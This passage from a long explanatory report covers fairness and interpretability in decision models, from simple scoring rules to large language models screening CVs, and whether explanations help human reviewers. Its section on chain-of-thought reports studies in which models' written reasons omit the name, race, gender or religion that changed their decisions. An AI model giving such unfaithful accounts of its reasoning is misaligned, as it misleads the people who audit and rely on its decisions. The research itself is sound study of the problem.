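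Something similar may have happened after some US localities barred employers from asking applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment cited by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks then grew. Employers who could no longer see the records may have used race to guess what was in them.

### How much the theorem establishes

The college example shows that greater complexity alone does not make a rule fairer. Using the essays for everyone produces the most graduates but gives disadvantaged applicants only 12 places, fewer than the exam-only rule does. The rule that improves both measures uses the essays only for disadvantaged applicants, so the college must know each applicant's group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend this by noting that many institutions already consider some kinds of disadvantage, such as where an applicant grew up.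 But if the law forbids using group membership, as it may with race, the better rule could be unavailable.

The equity measure also counts how many disadvantaged students are admitted, but not how many graduate. Of the 16.5 disadvantaged students admitted by exam alone, about 10.5 would graduate, compared with 10 of the 12 admitted by exam and essay. Some people would call the exam-and-essay rule almost as fair to the disadvantaged group, although it scores much worse on this measure.

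Readability itself doesn't cause the loss, since the general version of the proof also covers group-blind rules that pool people in ways too complicated for anyone to read. The proof may also not cover some readable models. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether their results extend to linear models, which can give almost every applicant a different score, and whose scores need not match the true averages. The same question is open for additive models like the one for pneumonia.

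The assumption about disadvantage is also demanding, because it must hold at every level of prospects, not just on average. In a counterexample from the paper, average prospects are 18.2 percent in the advantaged group and 17.4 percent in the disadvantaged one. A simple rule that uses only one of two facts sorts people into two cells, and the disadvantaged group has better prospects in both (82.5 versus 72 percent, and 5 versus 4.7 percent). Adding group membership to that rule makes it more efficient and also gives the disadvantaged group more places, the opposite of what happened at the college.

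In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Agarwal (2021) proved similar results, most of them without this assumption. Agarwal measures unfairness as a weighted sum of errors, in which rejecting good applicants from the disadvantaged group and accepting bad ones from the advantaged group count at least as heavily as the reverse errors. A perfect predictor is therefore perfectly fair by this measure, but not by Kleinberg and Mullainathan's equity measure. For every group-blind rule that pools people with different prospects, there is another that is more accurate and fairer by both measures.

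This removes one objection but not the others. Agarwal still assumes that group is irrelevant once the other facts are available, and the better rule still treats people with identical records differently according to their group. The new measure also overlaps with accuracy. According to Agarwal, optimising for fairness is the same as optimising for accuracy when the weights are equal, so it isn't surprising that a more accurate rule can do better on both.

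The largest gap between these theorems and practice is that they prove a better rule exists without showing that anyone can find it. The college in the example knows that its ten overlooked applicants have a 90 percent chance of graduating. A real college would have to estimate this from past students, and with only ten similar students to go on, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points. Training programs often select simpler models for this reason, since a model that makes fewer distinctions may fit past cases worse but predict new ones better. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge this, and see the loss of equity as a further drawback of choosing simpler models.

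### What happened with real data

Wang, Han, Rudin and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, compared simple and complex models for predicting reoffending. They used 1,954 records from Broward County and a much larger set from Kentucky, and predicted six kinds of reoffending, such as violent or drug crime, over six months and over two years. Black-box models did not perform significantly better than interpretable ones on any of these twelve tasks. The interpretable models also generally predicted better than COMPAS and the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a published points-based score that several US jurisdictions use before trial. Models trained in one place tended to do worse in the other, so the researchers recommend training them locally and updating them.

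Wang and colleagues assessed fairness by checking whether scores were calibrated and whether they ranked people about equally well within each group. In predicting two-year reoffending in Kentucky, a RiskSLIM points score and an explainable boosting machine approximately met both standards for Black and white defendants and for men and women. The Arnold score was not well calibrated at its higher values. Results for people whose race was recorded as "Other" were less consistent.

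These results are good evidence that readable models need not be less accurate on this kind of data, as Rudin argues. They are weaker evidence about fairness, because the fairness analysis covered two interpretable models and the Arnold score and did not test whether a black box could have been fairer. A calibrated score can also have very different false positive rates for two groups, as the COMPAS dispute showed.

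Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested how much accuracy an institution loses by making a model fairer. They worked with four programmes that could help only a limited number of cases:

| Programme | Cases it can select | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people | Race and ethnicity |
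| Safety inspections of apartment buildings, San Jose | Limited by staffing | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for pupils at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 pupils | Pupils who are old for their grade and others |
| Help for teachers' crowdfunding appeals, United States | 1,000 appeals | Richer and poorer schools |

The first three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth was a hypothetical programme based on public data. For each one, the team trained many models, including decision trees, logistic regressions and random forests. They wanted the programme to reach the same share of people in need in each group, a standard called equal opportunity. They kept the length of the list fixed, used past data to choose a separate cut-off for each group, and tested the cut-offs on later cases.

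Without the correction, the programmes would have reached a much larger share of people in need in one group than in another. In Johnson County the share reached was about 50 percent higher for white people, and in El Salvador it was up to 250 percent higher for one group. The correction greatly reduced these gaps. It changed the share of selected cases that really needed help by at most one percentage point in each of the four settings, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

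Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity helps explain why a model can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy. When a programme can take only the highest-scoring cases, many people just above and just below the cut-off are in need, so swapping some for others barely reduces accuracy. The loss could be larger if the programme has more places or the model predicts one group much less well. Their study compared fairness with accuracy and did not measure simplicity. But it suggests that an institution may not need a complex model to reduce a gap between two groups, since it can apply a different cut-off to each group using a readable score.

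The study also tested a more complex approach that chose the best model for each group separately and combined the results. In Johnson County this worked less well for Hispanic people, who made up about 11 percent of the people in the data. The researchers think that with so few cases, the selection process picked models that had done well by luck and then did worse on later data. When they resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20 percent, the combined model became competitive. A more complex model can be fairer in principle, but a small group may not provide enough data to train it, which is a practical difficulty the theorems leave out.

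### Training a readable model to be fair

Instead of correcting a model afterwards, a developer can make fairness a condition of training. For a decision tree or rule list, the program looks for the model that minimises

share of wrong predictions + penalty for size,

subject to |rate in group A − rate in group B| ≤ δ.

The rate can be, for example, the share of people approved or the false positive rate, and δ is the largest gap the developer will accept. A smaller δ rules out more models, so the best remaining one may make more mistakes. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2022) searches for such trees with mixed-integer optimisation, a method for problems in which whole numbers represent some of the choices, such as which question to ask at each branch.

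This is computationally hard, but the fairness limit can shorten the search for a rule list. If no list that begins with certain rules can both stay within the limit and beat the best list found so far, the program can discard all the lists that begin with them. Vidal and Ferry also report that leading programs for mixed-integer problems of this kind have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

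Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Triangle*, survey how fairness, interpretability and privacy affect each other. For the first two, they find both conflicts and synergies:

| Conflicts | Synergies |
|---|---|
| Simplifying a model can make it less accurate and less fair. | People can find and debate a bias more easily in a readable model. |
| It is hard to compute the best readable model that meets a fairness limit. | Attributions can help to locate the sources of a gap between groups. |
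| Some corrections for unfairness make a model harder to understand. | A fairness limit can reduce overfitting and lead to a smaller model. |
| Explanations can misrepresent how fair a model is, or serve some groups worse than others. | |

How much a fairness correction conflicts with interpretability depends on the method. If a developer transforms the inputs to remove information about race, a column that held income may now hold a number with no everyday meaning, and even a short rule based on it will be unreadable. Wang and colleagues noticed this problem while looking for ways to enforce fairness in their own models. Separate cut-offs like those in Johnson County are much easier to explain, although people may object to them for other reasons.

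Ferry and colleagues also describe experiments with points scores and decision diagrams in which strict limits on a model's size disproportionately harmed minority groups. This can happen when a program such as CORELS requires each rule to lower the overall error rate by at least one percentage point. Suppose a rule would cut a minority's error rate from 30 to 15 percent. If that minority is 5 percent of the population, the overall rate falls by only 0.75 points, and the program leaves the rule out. A rule that helped a majority half as much would qualify. The developer could lower the penalty for size, count the minority's errors more heavily, or use a hybrid model that sends difficult cases to a more complex one.

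Experiments do not support a general rule for how much fairness is lost by making a model simpler. In one study in the survey, researchers varied the number of inputs and found that the effect on fairness depended mainly on how the protected attribute was correlated with the other inputs and the outcome. In another study, the more interpretable models often performed worse at the same level of fairness, but how much worse depended strongly on the training method.

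### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A fairness constraint cannot improve a model's accuracy on its training data, because it only rules out some models. *Disciplining deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) points out that it need not reduce accuracy either. The Rashomon set, which contains all the models of nearly equal accuracy, may include some that are fair and some that are readable. Accuracy conflicts with either property only if no model in the set has it. Even if the set includes both fair models and readable ones, it may not contain a model that is both, since they could be different models.

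Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 past applicants, 500 from each group, of whom 400 in each group repaid:

| | Correct predictions | Good borrowers refused, group A | Good borrowers refused, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 900 | 20 (5%) | 50 (12.5%) |
| Model 2 | 897 | 34 (8.5%) | 38 (9.5%) |

The two models are about equally accurate. Model 2 shrinks the gap between the groups from 7.5 percentage points to one, although it refuses 14 more good borrowers from group A. Model 2 would be a candidate for what US discrimination law calls a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that serves the same purpose with less harm to a protected group.

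A lender can look for one as follows:

1. Train an accurate model and decide how much performance it could give up, such as half a percentage point.
2. Train many other models with different inputs, settings or random starting numbers, or with a penalty for unequal results.
3. Discard those that fall short of the required performance.
4. Compare the gaps between groups in the remaining models and choose one with a small gap.
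5. Test that model on new data, because the best of many candidates may have done well partly by luck.

In Johnson County, Rodolfa and colleagues trained a large range of models without any fairness correction and found significant disparities in all of them. Picking the fairest model would not have solved the problem, but adjusting the cut-offs largely did. A lender that compares only uncorrected models could therefore wrongly conclude that no fairer alternative exists.

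Mathematical bounds can make such a conclusion more reliable. Ferry and colleagues describe methods that calculate how fair any model could be on a given dataset without losing more than a chosen amount of accuracy. Other methods give tighter limits for models of a particular kind and size, such as a points score with at most five items. If the smallest possible gap for such a score is 4 points, and the lender's score has a gap of 4.5, it is hardly worthwhile to keep searching among scores of that size. The lender might still find a much fairer model by allowing a sixth item or using different data.

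### When the metrics miss what matters

Fazelpour has a more basic objection to debates about these trade-offs. Researchers and policymakers often find that two measurements conflict, assume that the underlying values conflict too, and then ask which value should have priority. This is a mistake if the measurements do not capture the values. Predictive accuracy, for example, measures only how well a model predicts the recorded outcome. Interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as safety or accountability, which a simpler model may not provide.

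Someone who judged the health algorithm by how accurately it predicted cost would have reported a conflict between accuracy and racial equity, although the model trained to predict illness served the programme's purpose better. In such cases, as Fazelpour argues, giving up some of a formal property, here accuracy at predicting cost, can serve both of the values that seemed to conflict.

The same objection applies to the simplicity theorem, which assumes that the score being simplified measures exactly what the institution cares about. If the full score is biased, leaving out some inputs could remove part of the bias. In the college example, this could happen if the essays mostly showed who had paid for coaching, and the college wrongly assumed they predicted graduation equally well in both groups.

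A model's effects also depend on the people who use it. Wang and colleagues cite Megan Stevenson's study of the Arnold score in Kentucky, where racial disparities in pretrial release appeared to grow after judges began using the score. The score is public and simple enough to calculate by hand, but judges in different counties responded to it differently. Within the same county, release increased by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. Wang and colleagues suggest that using the scores the same way in every county might have made release fairer across the state without any change to the model.

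## Can looking inside a large language model make its decisions fairer?

The models discussed so far use a table with the same columns for every applicant. A job application is mostly free text, and some employers now use large language models to read it. A large language model is a neural network that a company first trains to predict text, using an enormous number of documents, and then trains to follow instructions and behave acceptably, in a second stage called post-training. To screen applicants, an employer gives the model a CV and a written instruction, called a prompt, and asks whether to interview the candidate.

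A language model's input has no column for race or sex that an engineer could delete, and a first name, college or club may reveal either. It also has no fixed list of inputs whose effects an auditor could add up across applicants. However, the model can write out reasons for its decision in plain English. If those reasons faithfully described how it reached the decision, anyone could read them and check for discrimination.

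### The same CV under different names

An auditor can test for one kind of discrimination without any access to the model's workings. She submits the same CV twice, changes only the name, and compares the results. Economists developed this test for human employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to 14 language models, using 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each advertisement they made four pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. The models had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. Five of the 14 show the range of results:

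| Model and year | Pairs where only the White name got a yes | Pairs where only the Black name got a yes | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | 0.35 for Black names (not significant) | 5.80 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
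| GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | 381 | 527 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | 871 | 904 | 0.14 for Black names (not significant) | 0.11 for men (not significant) |

The race gap is the difference between the two counts divided by the 24,024 pairs. The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo is slightly larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at large US companies. Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black names, and none significantly favoured White names. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations of models, although they tested only one model from the older generation.

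The name can matter even when the gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, about 7 percent of the total, but the differences nearly cancelled out. The name may not explain all of these differences, because language models can answer identical requests differently, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026).

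The direction of a bias can also depend on what the model is asked. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate each candidate's salary. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent on average. GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women for interviews in the other study, estimated $899 more for men in one comparison. Part of the salary gap came from wording, since the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic". The researchers then gave both versions of 300 CVs the same wording. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior recruiter.

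Post-training seems to be a large part of why newer models favour women and Black candidates. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models before and after post-training and found that both advantages became about five times as large. They don't establish whether developers overcorrected on purpose.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

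The easiest way for an employer to reduce a model's bias is to add a warning to the prompt. Earlier studies found that this worked, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that it worked only because the test prompts contained so little detail.

The researchers took 111 real CVs from the information technology sector and used names and pronouns to signal whether the candidate was Black or White, and male or female. Every prompt included one of four warnings. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest explained at length why favouring any group is wrong. With an otherwise bare prompt, the four models with publicly available weights (the numbers set in training) had average race gaps of less than two points.

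The researchers then added the company's name, its office locations and a description of its culture copied from Meta's careers page, as a real employer might. They kept the same warnings, but the race gap rose to almost 12 points in one of the four models. Three leading commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever significant gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting every passage about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, and text from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps.

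Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

These prompts were more realistic than earlier ones, but Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the prompts still lacked a detailed job description, so the models had little to judge a candidate against except the company's culture. With a full list of requirements, the candidate's name might matter less.

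A study in Japan, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), also found that telling models to ignore gender did not meaningfully reduce bias. Five models scored 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format on a scale of 1 to 10, and female names raised the score by 0.16 points on average. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, but it also made GPT-4o refuse 42 percent of the requests because the redacted text triggered its safety filter.

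Removing names works only if nothing else reveals the candidate's background. Karvonen and Marks tested this by removing the names and adding membership of a college's alumni network, either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or Georgetown or Emory. In two of the four open models, candidates from the Black colleges had an advantage of 7.6 points. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so this gap is harder to interpret than one caused by a name. *Beyond the Name* (2026) warns that language models infer a candidate's background from clues throughout a CV, even after an employer has removed the explicit ones.

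### Can the written reasons be trusted?

Reading the model's reasons would be easier than running thousands of paired tests. Developers call the reasoning a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. Turpin, Michael and colleagues warned early about relying on it in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they found that adding text that suggested a particular answer significantly shifted the models' answers, but the models' reasoning never mentioned the added text.

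Karvonen and Marks looked for the same problem in hiring. They searched the reasoning of models with significant gaps for words related to race and gender, and had GPT-4o review it too. They found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was specifically trained to reason before answering. On 63 CVs, its decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, but its reasoning never mentioned this.

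In one of these cases, the candidate had about 20 years of experience in military IT. The candidate got an interview under the name Tamika Williams, because her skills were "transferable", but was rejected under the name Todd Baker, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. A recruiter who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to be suspicious.

A search for words like "race" can find only the biases that someone has already thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others:

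1. A language model reads a sample of 30 applications and suggests facts that might influence a decision.
2. For each fact, a program writes two versions of many applications, one that includes or emphasises the fact and one that doesn't.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. If the fact significantly changes the decisions, another model checks whether the reasoning cites it. The fact counts as an unmentioned bias if the reasoning cites it in at most 30 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

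They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. For hiring, they used Karvonen and Marks's CVs and found unmentioned biases in favour of women in five models and in favour of Black candidates in five. Most of these biases were 3 to 5 points. They also found biases that the program had not been set up to look for. Three models were more likely to approve a loan if the application suggested that the applicant's English was good, and one preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages.

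In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant but as outweighed by good credit for the other.

Training a model to reason does not seem to solve this. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a similar model without this training, and found the same number of unmentioned biases in each model's loan decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast was much more open than the others and mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. But a mention is weak evidence of honesty, because the count includes cases where Grok noted an applicant's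 background and called it irrelevant. The newest model in the study dates from November 2025, and later models may behave differently.

Other experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond a few prompts about hiring. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was usually below 0.6. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that, in response to separate questions, models sometimes argue plausibly both that X is bigger than Y and that Y is bigger than X.

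*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, by contrast, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. An incomplete explanation may be accurate in what it includes. This argument is less convincing for the two versions of the military CV, where the explanations gave opposite assessments of the same experience. Someone checking for discrimination also needs to know about the influence that was left out.

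### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

If neither warnings nor written reasons can be relied on, another option is to change what happens inside the model. As a language model reads a CV, each of its layers turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, so that moving an activation along the direction makes the concept more or less present. Karvonen and Marks looked for the directions for race and gender and neutralised them in four steps:

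1. Run the model on artificial descriptions of decisions about people, and average its activations separately for the White and the Black people described.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies. Scaled to length 1, this is the race direction, *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
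4. Whenever the model reads a CV, move every activation *v* to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v*·*u* is the activation's position along the race direction. If the average position is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, the midpoint *b* is 2. Activations at 2.7 and 1.2 would both move to 2, and the rest of each activation would stay the same. The researchers did this at every layer for both race and gender. They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

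The directions came from short artificial texts, so using them on real CVs was a fair test of whether they would transfer. These are the average gaps over the four warnings, in percentage points. Positive numbers favour Black candidates or women:

| Model | Race, bare prompt | Race, with Meta's details | Race, after the edit | Gender, with Meta's details | Gender, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
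| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

The edit also worked when a candidate's college was the only clue to their race. The two gaps of 7.6 points shrank to 2.1 and 1.0 points, now in favour of the candidates from Georgetown and Emory. This is the best evidence that the method found something more general than a reaction to names.

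The edit failed in some cases that the averages don't show. With one of the warnings, it increased Gemma-3 12B's gap in favour of women from 3.6 to 5.4 points. It also raised that model's acceptance rates from 48 percent of White candidates and 59 percent of Black candidates to 67 percent of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but removing a preference for one group doesn't explain why acceptance rose for both. The same model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points, while the other three models lost about one point or less.

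The edited models treated identical CVs more equally, but the study can't show whether they chose better people, because nobody knew which of the 111 candidates would have been good at the job. Real applicants' CVs also differ. If one group has had fewer chances to gain experience, a model that ignores race may still select fewer people from that group. Similarly, Begley and colleagues' census model still favoured men after it stopped using sex.

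Arcuschin and colleagues confirmed that there were gaps on these CVs but didn't test the edit. Other attempts at internal editing have had mixed results. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan removed about half the racial bias from two smaller models, but their method transferred poorly to differently worded prompts. *DSO* (2025), which proposes a rival technique, reports that two established ways of steering a model's activations reduced gender bias only with a greater loss in performance.

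### What the edit leaves in place

The method requires someone to name an attribute and collect examples of it. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender, with two groups each. The 29 models studied by Wang, Shen and Thaler selected disabled candidates 6 percent less often than otherwise identical ones, and post-training had more than doubled the penalty. An edit for race and gender is not designed to correct this. It also might not affect a preference for Spanish speakers, or the preference reported in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), which is unrelated to who the candidate is.

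*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four methods of correcting bias on ten models and found that reducing one type of bias, such as gender bias, often worsened others, such as racial or religious bias. The study measured stereotypes in text, so it does not show that the same happens in hiring decisions, but an employer that edits a model should check whether other biases have worsened.

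The edit may also leave information about race in the model. The formula removes only what lies along a single direction at each layer, and a model could store related information in other directions or in a more complicated form. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) show in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that a model can carry such information without any sign of it in its decisions. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, with only the name differing within each pair. It approved 27.3 percent of applicants with White names and 27.1 percent with Black names. But inside the model, the difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer until just before the end.

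To test whether this hidden difference could affect decisions, they multiplied it by as much as 40 and added it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with White names. At some middle layers, this turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. The opposite change, made for refused applicants with Black names, was much less effective at producing approvals. The original difference was only about 1 percent of the size of the activations. Multiplying it by 40 is a drastic change that wouldn't occur in ordinary use, so the experiment shows that the model could use race but doesn't establish that it does.

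Relying on the equal approval rates would still be unwise, because Gemma-3 12B's race gap in hiring grew from less than one point to ten when Karvonen and Marks added details about a company. A model that passes a name-swap test with one prompt may fail with another, so an auditor should test the exact prompt that the employer uses and repeat the test whenever it changes.

Neutralising a direction doesn't make a model interpretable either. Tripathy and Buckmann applied sparse autoencoders, which try to split a model's activations into features that people can recognise, and found no feature that clearly represented race. Karvonen and Marks could remove much of the influence of race without knowing how the model weighed anything else in a CV. A rejected candidate would learn no more about the decision from the edited model than from the original.

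Finally, most employers can't edit the model they use. As Hoffstedde and colleagues point out, changing a model's internal representations requires direct access to its weights, which the makers of closed models such as Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini do not give their customers. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in the commercial models but could edit only the four open ones. An outside auditor usually has even less access than the employer and may have to submit paired CVs without knowing the prompt.

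## Do explanations lead people to fairer decisions?

An employer that cannot edit its language model can still ask a recruiter to check the model's recommendations. In banks, hospitals and courts, too, a person often makes the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation. Many people who recommend explanations expect them to help that person catch discrimination before it affects anyone.

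Experiments on this subject measure three outcomes, which researchers often confuse: whether people judge a system to be fair, whether they notice that a particular result is unfair, and whether they make fairer decisions themselves. A recruiter might rate a biased model as fair because its explanations sound sensible. Or she might notice the bias but respond by rejecting the model's advice more or less at random, which wouldn't help the applicants harmed by the bias.

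### Judging and noticing

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers in the United States to judge a model that predicted reoffending from race, age, criminal record and type of charge. Some participants judged a version trained on the Broward County data, and others judged a version trained on the same data after the researchers had altered it to reduce racial bias. The alteration changed the model's weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036 and left accuracy at about 67 percent.

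Each participant read about six defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend. After each prediction, they saw the model's own prediction with one of four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Input influence | How strongly each input counts for or against everyone |
| Demographic | For each of the defendant's characteristics, how many past defendants who shared it had the predicted outcome |
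| Sensitivity | Which changes to this defendant's record would reverse the prediction |
| Case-based | What happened to past defendants with the same or similar records |

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly. The researchers had chosen two of the six defendants because changing only the defendant's race could reverse the original model's prediction.

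Participants rated the original model as less fair than the altered one. They also gave lower ratings to the predictions that could depend on race, and this difference was larger with the two explanations about the individual defendant (sensitivity and case-based) than with the two that described the model in general. The sensitivity explanation is counterfactual, so participants could read in it that a Black defendant would have got a better prediction if he had been white. Someone who saw only the general weights would have had to work this out.

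This is good evidence that the right explanation can help people notice unfairness, but the predictions that depended on race also had the lowest confidence scores, averaging 52 percent. A participant who learned that only about half of similar defendants had reoffended may have given a low rating because the evidence was weak, without thinking about race.

People's existing beliefs also affected what they noticed. About a third of participants were neutral or favourable towards using race to predict crime, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the altered one. The sensitivity explanation lowered ratings most among people who already objected to using race. This result is less certain because it appeared only after the researchers added participants' opinions to an analysis that had shown no such pattern. Participants who trusted machine learning in general became even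 more confident that a prediction was fair when they saw one of the general explanations.

Dodge and colleagues collected each participant's own prediction before showing the model's, so their experiment can't show whether an explanation would have changed anyone's decision.

### Overriding advice without knowing when it is wrong

A person reviewing a model's recommendations improves on its accuracy only if she overrides more wrong recommendations than right ones. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations and 60 are right. A reviewer who overrides 30 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones will make 54 correct decisions, fewer than the model alone. If she overrides 10 percent of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, she will make 74 correct decisions, with slightly fewer overrides in total. Researchers call the second pattern appropriate reliance. Over-reliance is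 following the model when it is wrong.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured perceived fairness and decisions in the same experiment. They recruited 600 people online and asked each to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person described was a professor or a teacher. Participants saw a model's recommendation and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. Recruiters do a similar task when they search online profiles for candidates, and a woman they mistake for a teacher may never hear about a professor's job.

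The researchers built one model that used words related to the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd", and another that used words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering". They picked 14 biographies on which both models made the same recommendation. Participants saw the recommendations with the job-related words highlighted, with the gendered words highlighted, or without any explanation. The advice was the same in all three conditions, so any difference between them came from the explanations.

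The models' advice was right for eight of the 14 people. All six mistakes followed gender stereotypes. The models labelled three women as teachers when they were professors, and three men as professors when they were teachers.

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Perceived fairness of the model, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
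| Gap between women and men in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |

*When Should Humans Override AI?* (Gallaga) compared explanations that showed participants gendered words with explanations that showed them job-related words. Neither made participants better at telling right advice from wrong, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Participants who saw gendered words overrode recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words. In particular, they were more likely to reject the label "teacher" for a woman, whether or not she was one. This halved the gap between male and female professors, but only by replacing some errors with others, since more male professors were labelled as teachers.

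The job-related words had the opposite effect. Participants rated that model as much fairer, although it made the same mistakes about the same people, and they followed its stereotyped advice more closely than participants who saw no explanation. Across the two groups with explanations, people who rated the model least fair overrode 52 percent of its recommendations, compared with 31 percent for those who rated it most fair. But the balance between helpful and harmful overrides was about the same at every level of perceived fairness.

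Participants seem to have applied fairness through unawareness, the rule that a model is fair if it ignores gender. In this experiment the rule happened to narrow the gap, because every mistake in the advice followed a stereotype. The same rule could easily widen the gap with a model like the corrected census model of Begley and colleagues, which used sex to offset inputs that favoured men.

The two explanations changed people's opinion of identical advice without helping them correct it. This main finding is hard to dismiss, even though the participants were not recruiters and some changes in particular kinds of override were only marginally significant.

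### Clinicians and biased advice

Professionals might do better because they know more about the decision. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and estimated each patient's likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

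Clinicians diagnosed two of the patients without help. For six more, they also saw a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another overestimated heart failure in patients with obesity, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*.

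About half of the clinicians also got explanations, in the form of heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. Without any AI, clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. Their accuracy changed as follows:

| | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded), which was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have raised or lowered accuracy. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have recovered less than two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

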